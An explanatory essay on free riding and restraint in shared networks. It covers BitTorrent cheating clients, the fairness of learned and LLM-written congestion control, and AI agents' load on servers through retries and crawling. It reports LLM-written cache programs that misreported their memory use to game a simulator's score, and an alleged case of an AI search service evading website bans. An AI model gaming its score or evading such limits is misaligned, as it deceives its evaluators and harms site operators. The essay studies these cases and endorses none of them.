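In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers, called peers, send files to one another instead of fetching them from a company's server. Users chose their own file-sharing programs and could switch to another in minutes. BitTorrent, the best-known system, originally sent its data over TCP, so its flows still slowed down under congestion. However, users could easily withhold their own upload capacity and download from other peers without contributing anything in return. Uploading constantly helped other peers but could slow down neighbours who shared the same Internet provider.

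### Free riding on Gnutella

Gnutella was an early file-sharing network that had no central server and did not require users to share files. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled its messages for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files. The top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all search responses. Users with fast connections were no more likely to share than those with slow ones.

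Defaults did not prevent free riding on Napster, a rival service. Its program saved downloads in a folder that other users could copy from, but people often got around this. Some also claimed to have slow modems so that others would not choose to download from them. The default was easy to avoid, and sharing used bandwidth and carried a risk of copyright lawsuits.

Adar and Huberman warned that such systems might collapse. Sirivianos, Park and colleagues, in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, cite a later study in which 85% of Gnutella's peers shared nothing. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) reports that the network's performance was getting worse. However, *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks*, a modelling study, concludes that these networks can work well despite significant free riding. Copying a song does not use it up, but the few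 peers who supply it can run out of upload capacity.

### BitTorrent's exchange rule

BitTorrent rewards peers for uploading. As its inventor, Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, describes it, the program works as follows:

1. It asks a server called a tracker for a random list of peers that want the same file, and connects to them. These peers form a "swarm".
2. It divides the file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte, and tells its neighbours in the swarm which pieces it has.
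3. Every ten seconds, it ranks its neighbours by how fast they have recently sent it data, and uploads to the fastest. By default, it serves four peers at a time.
4. It also uploads to one peer regardless of what that peer has sent, and changes this peer every 30 seconds. Later versions choose it at random.

The random upload gives newcomers something to trade and helps the program find better partners.

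Suppose a peer can upload 60 kilobytes per second (KBps) and divides this equally among the two neighbours sending to it fastest and one other chosen at random. Neighbours A, B, C and D send it 30, 20, 10 and 0 KBps. A and B get 20 KBps each, and the remaining 20 go to C or D at random. If D gets them and responds by sending 25 KBps, D replaces B as one of the two fastest at the next ranking.

Cohen compared this rule to tit-for-tat, a repeated-game strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. The random upload resembles the cooperative first move. A BitTorrent peer can also retaliate more easily than a TCP sender, because it knows exactly what each neighbour has sent it.

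But true tit-for-tat would treat each neighbour according to how that neighbour behaved. In the example, C sends 10 KBps and may get nothing, while A sends 50% more than B and gets the same. The exchange also ends when the download does. Sirivianos and colleagues point out that a peer can accept free initial uploads from many others and leave without repaying any of them. The protocol does not enforce the rule either. Cohen noted that the choice of whom to serve is not technically part of the protocol, so an altered program can still trade with ordinary ones.

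### Downloading without uploading

*Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher, Moore and colleagues, 2006) describes BitThief, a program that downloaded entire files without contributing any real data. It connected to as many peers as possible and collected the data they uploaded to randomly chosen peers. It achieved high download rates with simple tricks, even when no peer in the swarm had the whole file.

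Sirivianos and colleagues built a similar client, which contacted the tracker every 15 seconds as if it were a newcomer. In 12 of 15 public swarms, it finished downloading before an ordinary client that started at the same time, though they tried each swarm only once. They then varied the share of free riders among about 300 peers downloading a 12 MB file.

| Free riders | Average time for free riders (seconds) | Average time for ordinary peers (seconds) |
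|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 |
| 10% | 823 | 872 |
| 40% | 1,299 | 1,290 |
| 60% | 1,720 | 1,581 |

Free riders downloaded faster than other users while free riding was rare. If users cared only about speed and copied whichever group was faster, free riding would stop spreading at around 40% of users, but by then everyone's downloads would take about three quarters longer. It might spread further if users also wanted to save upload capacity.

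Some users also had a legal reason not to upload. In a blog post, Errata Security (2007) described filling a 2 Mbps line with popular downloads while uploading only corrupted data, and argued that the record industry could sue people only for uploading.

### Paying each peer the minimum

BitTyrant did upload, but it tried to get more in return. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues based BitTyrant's design on measurements of more than 300,000 BitTorrent addresses in April 2006. They found that many peers sent far more than they needed to. A peer sending 100 KBps to each partner could cut this to 15 KBps and reduce its chance of receiving data in return by only 1%. Cutting from 15 KBps to 10 KBps would reduce that chance by roughly 40%.

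For each neighbour, BitTyrant estimates *u*, the upload rate needed to get a response, and *d*, the download rate it would get back. It ranks neighbours by *d*/*u* and serves them in that order until it runs out of upload capacity. It raises *u* by 20% if a neighbour does not respond, and lowers it by 10% if the neighbour has responded for three rounds in a row. In the example with four neighbours, A would discover that it could send 11 KBps instead of 30 and still outrank C, which would leave 19 KBps to use elsewhere.

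Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant alongside Azureus, then the most popular client, in 114 live swarms, with each client's uploads capped at 128 KBps. BitTyrant's median download was 1.72 times as fast as Azureus's, and a quarter of its downloads took at most half as long.

They then gave BitTyrant to all 350 peers in a test swarm. When peers still gave away the capacity they didn't need for trading, downloads were faster than with Azureus, because the fastest peers found enough partners sooner. When fast peers instead withheld uploads that no longer improved their own downloads, the average download time rose from 314 seconds to 733 for a slow peer, and from 108 to 190 for a peer with 100 KBps of upload capacity. Each peer still had a reason to use BitTyrant whatever the others did, as in Park's game.

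The released version of BitTyrant always gave away its spare capacity. On the University of Washington's *BitTyrant* page, its designers answered "maybe" when asked whether performance would suffer if everyone used it. *Building BitTyrant, a (more) strategic BitTorrent client* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007) reports that users had downloaded it hundreds of thousands of times by August 2007. Millions of people used BitTorrent every day.

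### BitTorrent as an auction

In *BitTorrent is an Auction*, Levin, LaCurts and colleagues argued that BitTorrent works as an auction and had never used tit-for-tat. In their model, each peer auctions its upload capacity, and its neighbours bid by sending it data. The highest bidders win equal shares, so the best strategy is to bid just enough to win, as BitTyrant does. A peer with enough capacity could also pose as several bidders and win several shares.

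Their remedy was to reward each neighbour in proportion to its bid. If a peer has upload capacity *B* and neighbour *i* sent it *bᵢ* in the previous round, that neighbour receives

*B* × *bᵢ* / (*b*₁ + … + *bₙ*)

In the example, A, B, C and D would get 30, 20, 10 and 0 KBps. If A cut its bid to 11, it would get about 16, whereas under BitTorrent's rule it would still get 20. A user would gain nothing by splitting a bid among false identities, because the smaller bids would together earn the same share. Levin and colleagues' working client, PropShare, applied the formula to 80% of its capacity and used the rest to try new partners.

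The formula has the same form as the one for a first-in, first-out queue, where senders gain by flooding the link. In a file-sharing swarm, however, the data a peer sends helps the other peers, so proportional shares reward peers for helping others by sending more.

A selfish peer can still gain by departing from the rule, but in simulations even a peer with complete information about the others could improve its speed by less than 1%. PropShare outperformed ordinary BitTorrent in 20 of 21 live swarms and performed comparably to BitTyrant. In test swarms that mixed PropShare and BitTyrant peers, the PropShare peers finished sooner at every ratio tested, although an all-BitTyrant swarm was faster than an all-PropShare swarm.

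Levin and colleagues found that a peer could also cheat by hiding some of the pieces it had, which kept its neighbours interested for longer. When every peer did this, downloads took 12% longer on average. Proportional shares also give a peer no reason to keep uploading once its download is complete.

### The load on everyone else

The rule that led peers to upload to one another also encouraged them to use all of their upload capacity. Cohen presented it as an advantage that BitTorrent moved the cost of uploading from publishers to downloaders, whose uploads were often "not even metered". Internet providers bore much of that cost. A BitTorrent user also uploaded over several connections at once, which gave them a larger share of any bottleneck they shared with other users, and could keep those connections open all day. Briscoe complained of this pattern.

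Comcast, the largest cable provider in the United States, responded by breaking connections with forged TCP "reset" packets, which close a connection when received. The forged packets appeared to come from the other peer. Comcast mainly targeted users who already had the complete file and were only uploading. Robb Topolski, a Comcast customer, reported the interference in 2007, and the Associated Press confirmed it with its own tests that October.

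Comcast defended the practice as a way to manage congestion. In August 2008, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled 3–2 that it was not reasonable network management, partly because Comcast interfered whether or not the network was congested. The commission imposed no fine but ordered Comcast to stop by the end of the year. Comcast had already announced in March that it would switch to a new method, which temporarily gave heavy users lower priority on congested parts of the network, whatever program they ran. In 2010, a federal appeals court overturned the ruling because the FCC had not shown that it had the authority to make it.

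### A client that yields

BitTorrent, Inc., the company Cohen co-founded, developed a congestion control algorithm that is less aggressive than TCP and built it into its popular client µTorrent. The IETF published a version as an Experimental specification, *Low Extra Delay Background Transport (LEDBAT)* (Shalunov, Hazel and colleagues, 2012), which was designed to use spare capacity but yield quickly to standard TCP flows.

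LEDBAT slows down when a queue grows, without waiting for it to overflow. The receiver measures each packet's one-way delay, and the sender subtracts the lowest delay of the past few minutes to estimate the time spent queueing. The two computers' clocks need not agree, because a constant difference between them cancels out. In each round trip, the congestion window changes by about

gain × (target − queueing delay) / target

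packets. With a target of 100 milliseconds and a gain of 1, a queueing delay of 50 milliseconds adds half a packet, and a delay of 150 removes half a packet. A competing TCP flow that reacts only to loss keeps lengthening the queue, so LEDBAT keeps giving way. LEDBAT also halves its window after a loss.

LEDBAT can yield to other traffic only if the queue grows long enough for the delay to reach its target. If a router drops packets before then, LEDBAT competes like standard TCP. A router with fair queuing also prevents LEDBAT from yielding its share, although other traffic then has less need for it to yield.

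Shalunov and colleagues explained that background applications are meant not to interfere with interactive ones, and that standard TCP may be too aggressive for this. Bortzmeyer's *RFC 6817* (2012) described LEDBAT as a protocol that goes slower to be a good citizen of the network.

Yielding probably also helped µTorrent's users, because a full upload line often did the most harm to their own web browsing, games and calls. If an upload fills a 128-kilobit-per-second line whose modem can hold 64,000 bytes, packets from other programs wait four seconds. Without LEDBAT, users could close the program or set a low upload limit, which would have reduced what other peers sent back. With it, they could leave the program open to use the line whenever the line was otherwise idle.

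BitTorrent, Inc. also had a reason to reduce congestion because providers would then have less excuse to block its software. The company worked with Comcast after the dispute, which fits the idea that pressure from providers influenced it. The timing does not show how much that pressure mattered, since the company had a commercial reason to fix slow home connections anyway.

### Incentives, defaults or pressure

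Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well "simply because most people use client software as-is". Free riding could be faster than obeying the rule, so incentives alone can't explain why most peers uploaded. Piatek and colleagues also mention an alternative explanation from David Hales and Simon Patarin, who argued that swarms with many generous peers survive while selfish swarms die out.

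Gnutella and Napster show that defaults alone weren't enough either. BitTorrent's exchange rule probably helped because users who turned down the upload setting in an ordinary client, the easiest way to cheat, could expect slower downloads. To gain by cheating, they had to find and install a specially designed client.

Most users did switch from the original client, however. In the 2006 measurements, only 2% of peers ran the reference version of BitTorrent, while 47% ran Azureus, 20% BitComet and 15% µTorrent. But the popular programs still uploaded by default, so the software makers' choice again mattered most. Like a large TCP vendor, the maker of a leading client would often have hurt its own users by changing that default.

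Outside pressure explains little of the uploading, since lawsuits and Comcast's resets both discouraged it. Such pressure more plausibly helps explain the adoption of LEDBAT, which a single company could give to millions of users in an update. They had little reason to remove it, because it protected their own connections as well as their neighbours'.

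## Whether congestion control designed by machine learning shares fairly

µTorrent's programmers wrote LEDBAT so that it would yield to other traffic. Since 2013, researchers have also used computers to search for congestion control rules that score well in test networks. Nobody then decides directly how a sender responds to a loss, but people still choose the score, the test networks and the competing traffic.

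### From Remy to Orca

Remy, a program by Keith Winstein and Hari Balakrishnan (2013), used offline simulations to find a table of rules for changing a sender's window. A designer specified a range of networks and an objective. Every simulated sender ran the same rules, and the objective added up the results for all of them, so rules that starved some senders scored badly.

PCC Allegro (2015) moved the search into the live connection. The sender tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate, then moves towards whichever gives it more utility. PCC Vivace (2018) also uses the size of the difference in utility to decide how far to move.

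Aurora (2019) uses a small neural network trained in advance by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. Orca (2020) combines a neural network with CUBIC. CUBIC changes the window at every acknowledgement, and the network corrects the window at longer intervals. Orca's designers expected CUBIC to help keep flows fair.

### Selfish learners that share equally

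A Vivace sender with rate *x* tries to maximize

*x*ᵗ − *b* × *x* × (rate at which the round-trip time is rising) − *c* × *x* × (loss rate)

where *t* is between 0 and 1, and *b* and *c* are positive constants. The formula includes only the sender's own rate, delay and losses. Even so, Vivace's designers proved that any number of senders with this utility function converge to equal rates on a shared bottleneck.

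Suppose two senders transmit at 20 and 80 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link, with *t* = 0.9 and *c* = 11.35, and ignore delay. While the link has a little room, an extra megabit per second raises the slower sender's utility by 0.67 and the faster one's by 0.58, so the slower one speeds up a little more. Once the link is full, an extra megabit per second also causes losses across all of a sender's traffic, which lowers the slower sender's utility by 2.3 and the faster one's by 9.1. The net change is about −1.6 for the slower sender and −8.5 for the faster one, so the faster sender slows down about five times as sharply. The gap between their rates shrinks, much as it does under AIMD.

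The theorem requires all senders to use the same utility function. If an owner lowered *c*, their sender would slow down less than its competitors. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, also question whether the theorem assumes equal round-trip times. In their tests, the flow with the shorter round trip dominated, probably because Vivace repeats its trials once per round trip, so that flow could adjust more often.

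### A reward that counts one flow

Aurora's reward, as Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, give it, is

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction. Suppose an Aurora flow and a CUBIC flow each get 100 packets per second, with a latency of 0.1 seconds and 1% loss. Aurora's reward is 1,000 − 100 − 20 = 880. If Aurora speeds up until it gets 180 packets per second and CUBIC gets 20, latency might double and loss might rise to 5%. The reward is then 1,800 − 200 − 100 = 1,500. CUBIC's lost 80 packets per second do not enter the calculation.

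Aurora's training conditions also matter, because it trained alone on simulated links that dropped up to 5% of packets at random. A sender gains nothing by slowing down after a random loss, and a 5% loss rate reduces Aurora's reward only as much as a drop in throughput of 10 packets per second. CUBIC, by contrast, slows down after every loss, whatever the cause.

For a course project, Mbrice and Liu retrained Aurora in a simplified simulator and ran it against one CUBIC flow. They also tried quadrupling the loss penalty, adding a penalty for exceeding an estimated fair share, and giving Aurora extra inputs about competing flows.

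| Version of Aurora | Aurora (Mbps) | CUBIC (Mbps) | Ratio | Harm to CUBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.03 | 0.32 | 9.5 | 0.24 |
| Larger loss penalty | 2.35 | 0.45 | 5.2 | 0.12 |
| Fair-share penalty | 3.24 | 0.25 | 13.0 | 0.33 |
| Extra inputs | 3.17 | 0.28 | 11.4 | 0.28 |

The ratios make the damage to CUBIC look worse than it was. When CUBIC ran alongside the unmodified version, it lost only about a quarter of the throughput it had alone. So most of the gap came from capacity that CUBIC would not have used anyway, probably because of random losses.

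Penalizing a flow for taking too much did not reliably produce fairness, even between Aurora flows. Two unmodified flows scored 0.90 on Chiu and Jain's fairness index, about what a two-to-one split would give. When one flow was trained with the penalty, the score was 0.88 at best, and it fell to 0.64 with the strongest penalty. Mbrice and Liu suggest that this version had learned to speed up while it was alone on the link, before the penalty applied, and then held its position. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

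### Fairness among copies

Mazilu and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 6,270 flows over 404 hours on an emulated network. It included two newer algorithms, Sage and Astraea. Sage learns from recordings of existing Linux algorithms, including some made in competition with CUBIC. Astraea trains several flows together and includes fairness among them in the reward. The researchers used the trained models released by the designers of Orca, Sage and Astraea.

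In the main tests, two flows shared a 100 Mbps link. The two flows in each test had the same round-trip time, which was between 20 and 200 milliseconds, and the second started after the first had run for a quarter of its time. Shallow buffers held 0.2 times the bandwidth-delay product, and deep buffers held four times that product.

| | Two copies | Against CUBIC, shallow buffer | Against CUBIC, deep buffer |
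|---|---|---|---|
| Vivace | mostly equal | gets less | gets less |
| Orca | often very unequal | takes nearly everything | usually gets less |
| Sage | mostly equal | often gets more | gets much less |
| Astraea | equal within its training range | closer to equal | gets much less |
| BBR version 3 | unequal with a deep buffer | takes much more | closer to equal on long paths |

With a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, one Orca flow consistently got more than twice as much as the other. CUBIC alone was much fairer, so combining it with a neural network had weakened the fairness it was supposed to give Orca. Astraea, the only one of the four with fairness in its reward, also shared almost equally when the two flows had different round-trip times, unlike CUBIC, Vivace and Sage.

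Astraea's designers reported even better results. Mazilu and colleagues found that the configuration files released with Astraea turned on fair queuing, and they suspect that the emulated routers did part of the sharing in the original tests.

### Sharing with CUBIC

Algorithms that shared fairly with copies of themselves did not share fairly with CUBIC. Astraea and Vivace usually yielded bandwidth to CUBIC, because it fills the buffer and both algorithms treat the longer delays as a penalty. With a deep buffer and round trips above 60 milliseconds, CUBIC took almost the whole link from Astraea. With a shallow buffer, delay hardly rises, so the same penalty restrains a sender much less. When several CUBIC flows shared such a link with one Astraea flow, Astraea got at least ten times as much bandwidth as the average CUBIC flow. Orca got up to a hundred times as much, while BBR version 3 got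 two to three times as much.

Which flow started first also mattered. With a medium buffer, Orca dominated CUBIC if Orca started first. If CUBIC started first, the two converged to roughly equal shares, because Orca never measured the path empty and so underestimated its capacity.

A company has little reason to deploy an algorithm that loses most of its bandwidth to CUBIC. It could retrain the algorithm with a smaller delay penalty, and would have no commercial reason to stop reducing the penalty once the shares were equal.

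### Outside the training conditions

Astraea's training covered links of 40 to 100 Mbps with round trips of 10 to 140 milliseconds. When Mazilu and colleagues ran four Astraea flows with 200-millisecond round trips, the rates settled quickly but very unequally, and the first flow kept most of the link's capacity. Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* that three Astraea flows shared a 100 Mbps link fairly but a 350 Mbps link poorly. Sage's training included at most two CUBIC flows, and the ratio of Sage's throughput to the average CUBIC flow's grew as more CUBIC flows joined.

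AIMD has no such range, because halving evens out two flows' rates in the same way whether the link carries 1 Mbps or 1,000.

Tian and colleagues traced Astraea's failure to its inputs. Flows reach equal shares only if a large flow responds to a given delay or loss more cautiously than a small one, so the neural network needs information about the flow's throughput. But throughputs on a 350 Mbps link are outside the range it was trained on. When they removed the throughput inputs and retrained Astraea, it could hardly converge even on links like those used in training.

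Their own algorithm, Jury, handles fairness outside the neural network. The neural network receives only changes in delay and loss, which are the same for all flows at a bottleneck, and outputs a range of possible rate changes. A hand-written formula then sets the rate change within that range, lower for large flows and higher for small ones. Jury estimates a flow's share of the link by changing its rate and measuring the throughput. On a full first-in, first-out link, a flow with 80% of the capacity gains only about 2% more throughput by sending 10% faster, while a flow with 20% gains about 8%.

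Tian and colleagues report good fairness for Jury across a wide range of conditions, on links from 5 Mbps to 10 Gbps. Mazilu and colleagues wanted to test Jury too but found no usable code or clear procedure for reproducing its results.

Testers can't try every combination of link, buffer and competing traffic, but they can automate the search for harmful ones. Ware and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most harmful settings found so far. In 300 experiments, it found levels of harm similar to those found in a systematic sweep of 3,500 experiments.

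### Code written by language models

Language models can write congestion control as ordinary code, which people can read more easily than the weights of a neural network. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues describe PolicySmith, which works as follows:

1. A person writes a template for the code and a program that scores candidates.
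2. A language model writes many candidates.
3. A checker rejects code that breaks the technical rules.
4. The best candidates become examples for the next round.

For congestion control, Dwivedula and colleagues tested only whether the method could produce code that runs safely inside Linux. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the kernel's safety check on the first attempt, and 19 more passed after the model received the error messages. On an emulated 12 Mbps link, the working programs used between 23% and 98% of the capacity. Dwivedula and colleagues reported no test with competing flows. The safety check rejects code that could crash or hang the computer, so a program that never reduced its sending rate could pass it.

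The same group's later work shows how a search can exploit its score. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rules for what a cache should discard. Several programs, including the one with the best score, reported using 16 bytes of memory per object when they used up to 40. The simulator therefore let them hold more than the cache's real capacity, which raised their scores. Vulcan prevents this by limiting the model to small decision functions in a restricted language. Such limits would stop congestion control code from falsifying its measurements, but the code could still take as much bandwidth as the score allowed.

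Later projects on congestion control scored algorithms on different criteria. Li, Cheng and Stoica (2026) had a language model improve a data-centre algorithm over 100 rounds, which took about an hour and a half. In their simulation, where ten new flows arrived at once at a receiver that already had a long flow, the resulting algorithm shortened the average queue by 49%. The score rewarded high throughput and short queues but did not measure how the flows divided the capacity.

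*Utility Function is All You Need* (Rozen-Schiff, Schiff and Schmid, 2026) presents GenCC, which has a language model write utility functions for senders similar to Vivace's. Each of five connections has a minimum requirement, and the score depends on the connection that gets the smallest fraction of what it needs, so a function that starves one connection scores badly. The best functions beat an earlier hand-written one by 37% to 142% on this measure, and two connections with identical requirements got equal shares. All the connections belonged to the same experiment and ran the same function, so the score did not penalize functions that would harm someone else's CUBIC flow.

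*Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion Control* (Zhang, Bagheri and Xu, 2026) describes NECC, a system that deliberately favours one user. NECC prompts a live-streamer in ordinary language for the quality the stream needs, uses a language model to rewrite CUBIC accordingly, and provides a script that installs the result. Zhang and colleagues limited the stream to a set fraction of the home's line, such as half, and required it to slow down as CUBIC does if losses exceed 5%.

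In one test, a 30 Mbps video stream shared a 60 Mbps line with up to four other flows. The rewritten CUBIC kept video quality good on congested lines, where the original did not. If the stream took its full 30 Mbps beside four other flows, each of those would get 7.5 Mbps instead of an equal share of 12, though Zhang and colleagues gave no figures for them. Generating a typical program with a 2024 model cost about seven cents. If most people have left their congestion control alone because changing it is difficult, tools like this weaken that protection by making the change easier.

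A language model can also set the congestion window directly. In simulations reported in *CCA Reimagined* (Qin, Wang and Shangguan, 2026), the model received recent measurements and chose the next window. Its instructions included avoiding growth that would crowd out other flows. Three such flows converged to nearly equal shares, but BBR dominated them. On one simulated link, BBR took 66% of the capacity and two model-controlled flows took 22% and 11%. Qin and colleagues then made the model more aggressive without reprogramming, by adding a sentence to the prompt that told it to push harder if other flows seemed to be suppressing it. BBR's share fell to 50%, and the other two rose to 27% and 22%.

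In an earlier version, the model's instructions were to reduce the window by some factor under congestion, without specifying the factor. The model always cut the window by exactly half. Qin and colleagues attribute this to classical algorithms or textbooks in its training data.

### What is in use

The learned algorithms tested here are research prototypes built as simulations, separate programs or modified Linux kernels. Sage, for example, was released only with an old precompiled kernel. *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025) avoids changing the kernel by applying a language model's patches to the BBR code in Microsoft's QUIC software.

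Some companies may use learned algorithms without saying so. Brown and colleagues, presenting their proposal for Recursive Congestion Shares, list a "Wild West" that includes BBR and MVFST-RL, a reinforcement learning system built on Facebook's QUIC software.

### The method or the objective

Congestion control written by hand can also be unfair. In the two-flow tests, the hand-written BBR version 3 took more bandwidth from CUBIC on shallow buffers than Vivace or Astraea did. *FRCC*, by Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, lists Reno as well as BBR among the algorithms that can starve flows when delays vary. Learned algorithms can share equally, as Vivace's selfish senders do and as Astraea's senders do within its training range. Mbrice and Liu nearly halved Aurora's advantage over CUBIC by changing one number in its reward. This evidence suggests that much of the unfairness to older algorithms comes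 from what designers chose to reward and which competitors they included in training.

But a good objective is not enough. Astraea's reward included fairness, yet its flows still shared bandwidth badly on faster links and longer paths. The learning method caused this failure, because a neural network can match a fair rule on its training examples without learning one that works elsewhere. Jury solved this by using a rule its designers wrote themselves.

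An automated search is also more likely than a programmer to exploit an omission in the objective. Programmers who adapted Reno or CUBIC usually kept its response to loss, even if nobody asked them to. A search keeps that response only if it improves the score or if the search starts from code or training data that already contains it. The model that halved its window apparently started from such code or data.

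## Whether AI agents would show restraint on shared networks and services

Many people already use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as fetching web pages or running code, to complete a task. An agent can burden other people's systems at three levels. The first is its packets, which normally pass through the TCP or QUIC software of the computer it runs on. That software slows them under congestion whatever the model is doing. The second is its requests, because TCP doesn't limit how many an agent makes, how often it repeats a failed one or how many sessions it runs in parallel. The third is the software that sends its packets and requests, which an agent that can run code may alter.

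Congestion control can't detect most server overload caused by requests. For example, a request might take a server one second of database work and return a 10-kilobyte page. The page fits in the initial congestion window of ten packets, so the window never limits the transfer, and the network path shows no congestion even if the server is overloaded.

Software is also getting easier to change. Jarred Sumner reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Claude, an AI model, translated about 535,000 lines of a program into another programming language in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Changing how a program retries takes only a few lines, so technical difficulty would do little to keep a retry limit in place.

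### Collapse by retry

In 1986, senders overloaded the network with copies of packets. Programs can overload a server in the same way by repeating requests. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's guide to running large services, gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second when users generate 10,100. In the first second, it rejects 100. If client programs retry each rejected request a second later, the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200, then 10,300 and rejects 300. After a minute it receives about 16,000 requests a second, although users' demand is still only 1% above capacity.

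A retry storm can outlast its cause. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a server with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a load of 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the capacity returns to 1,000, the server is still overloaded, so requests keep failing and clients keep retrying.

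Engineers call this a metastable failure. It has the same structure as Nagle's congestion collapse, which also continued after the burst that started it. Huang and colleagues list "persistent congestion" among the names engineers had given such failures, along with retry storms and death spirals. They attribute 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service in a decade to metastable failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud company, reports that existing safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of cloud failures. Metastable failures are rare, but systems don't recover from them unaided. In an example from Google, if only a tenth of the servers are healthy in a service that normally handles 10,000 requests a second, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover.

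Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed requests. If a web page, the server behind it and the next server each try a request up to four times, one click can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to an overloaded database. An AI agent that also tries the whole action four times would raise the maximum to 256.

The usual remedy is exponential backoff, as in TCP's retransmission timer, with a random delay so that clients do not all retry together. If 1,000 clients fail at the same instant, they all come back at once if each waits exactly one second, but the server gets only about 100 a second if each picks a random moment in the next ten seconds.

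Google also recommends a retry budget, for example 60 retries a minute for each running program. If a program makes 1,000 requests in a minute and all of them fail, three retries each would add 3,000 requests, but the budget allows only 60. Servers can help by rejecting excess requests with little processing and returning a status code that means "overloaded". This relies on the client's software to stop retrying, just as source quench messages relied on hosts to slow down, and an ARPANET host ignored those messages in 1983.

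A client can gain by ignoring this advice. If a server accepts half of all requests at random, trying up to four times instead of once raises a client's chance of success from 50% to 94%.

### Crawlers and robots.txt

The longest record of voluntary limits on automated requests comes from crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk. A website's operator can publish a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages, or to wait a certain time between requests, but compliance is voluntary. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger system, calls the file "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

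Demand for training data made these requests much more common. According to figures cited in *terms.txt*, restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in the studied training collections in April 2023. By April 2024, they covered more than 5% of that text, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

Researchers have found that web crawlers partly comply with robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that crawlers run by search-optimisation companies complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, though individual bots varied widely. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises two earlier studies. One found that major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt, while the other found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some violations to spoofing, in which one bot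 uses another's name.

Bots were less likely to comply with stricter requests, complying most with a delay between visits and least with a complete ban. This fits the view that restraint lasts where it requires little sacrifice, since a delay only slows a crawler, while a ban keeps it from getting the content at all. But a bot that seldom visits a site may satisfy a delay without ever reading robots.txt.

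Apart from the crawl delay, robots.txt covers which pages a crawler may fetch, not how much load it may impose. A crawler can obey every ban and still overwhelm a small server with requests for permitted pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs collecting images. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, because they also fetch obscure pages that only Wikimedia's main data centres hold. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia caches near them.

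It can also be hard to establish who sent a request. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading website bans. Cloudflare had set up new websites that banned all bots, and Perplexity's service still answered questions about their contents. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from other addresses, labeled as coming from an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own. It also argued that an assistant is not a crawler when it fetches a page because a user has just asked about it. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots. If Perplexity's distinction holds, robots.txt may not apply to the many AI agents that act on a user's request.

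### GitHub's load from coding agents

GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing program code, has received much of the new traffic from coding agents. According to company figures reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026), agents drafted 17% of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. They drafted 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that agents accounted for more than half of the growth in all pull requests. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so their real share may be higher.

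GitHub began work in October 2025 on a tenfold increase in capacity, but by February it was planning for thirtyfold, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that GitHub added 4 million processor cores during the year. Demand still exceeded capacity on 17 August, when traffic reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to scale with it. The overload spread to the systems that check users' identities and disrupted much of the site. The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026).

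Errors set off a loop of retries in client software, which prolonged the incident because engineers had to stop the loop before they could safely restore traffic. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) attributed the loop to a bug. The newsletter Main Branch traces the bug to the code editor VS Code and estimates that requests for access tokens rose from 7,000–9,000 to 70,000–100,000 a second. Retries had also slowed the recovery from an outage on 6 August, when the machines that run automated jobs got stuck trying to start jobs that were no longer valid.

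Limits can also cause failures. On 9 April, one of GitHub's internal services exceeded a limit on its requests, and a caching bug kept the limit in force for too long. GitHub wrote in an incident report that about 84% of attempts to start a session with its own coding agent failed during a period of four and a half hours.

The retries came from ordinary programs with bugs, so these incidents are weak evidence of how a language model responds when a server is busy. Agents probably contributed to the growth in demand that made the overloads possible, but GitHub did not blame them for the August peak. The incidents are more useful as evidence that software can lack restraint even when restraint clearly serves the company that writes it. GitHub owned the services on both sides of many of these requests and suffered the outages itself, yet it began to apply consistent retry limits and budgets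 among its services only after August.

### Signatures, puzzles and payment

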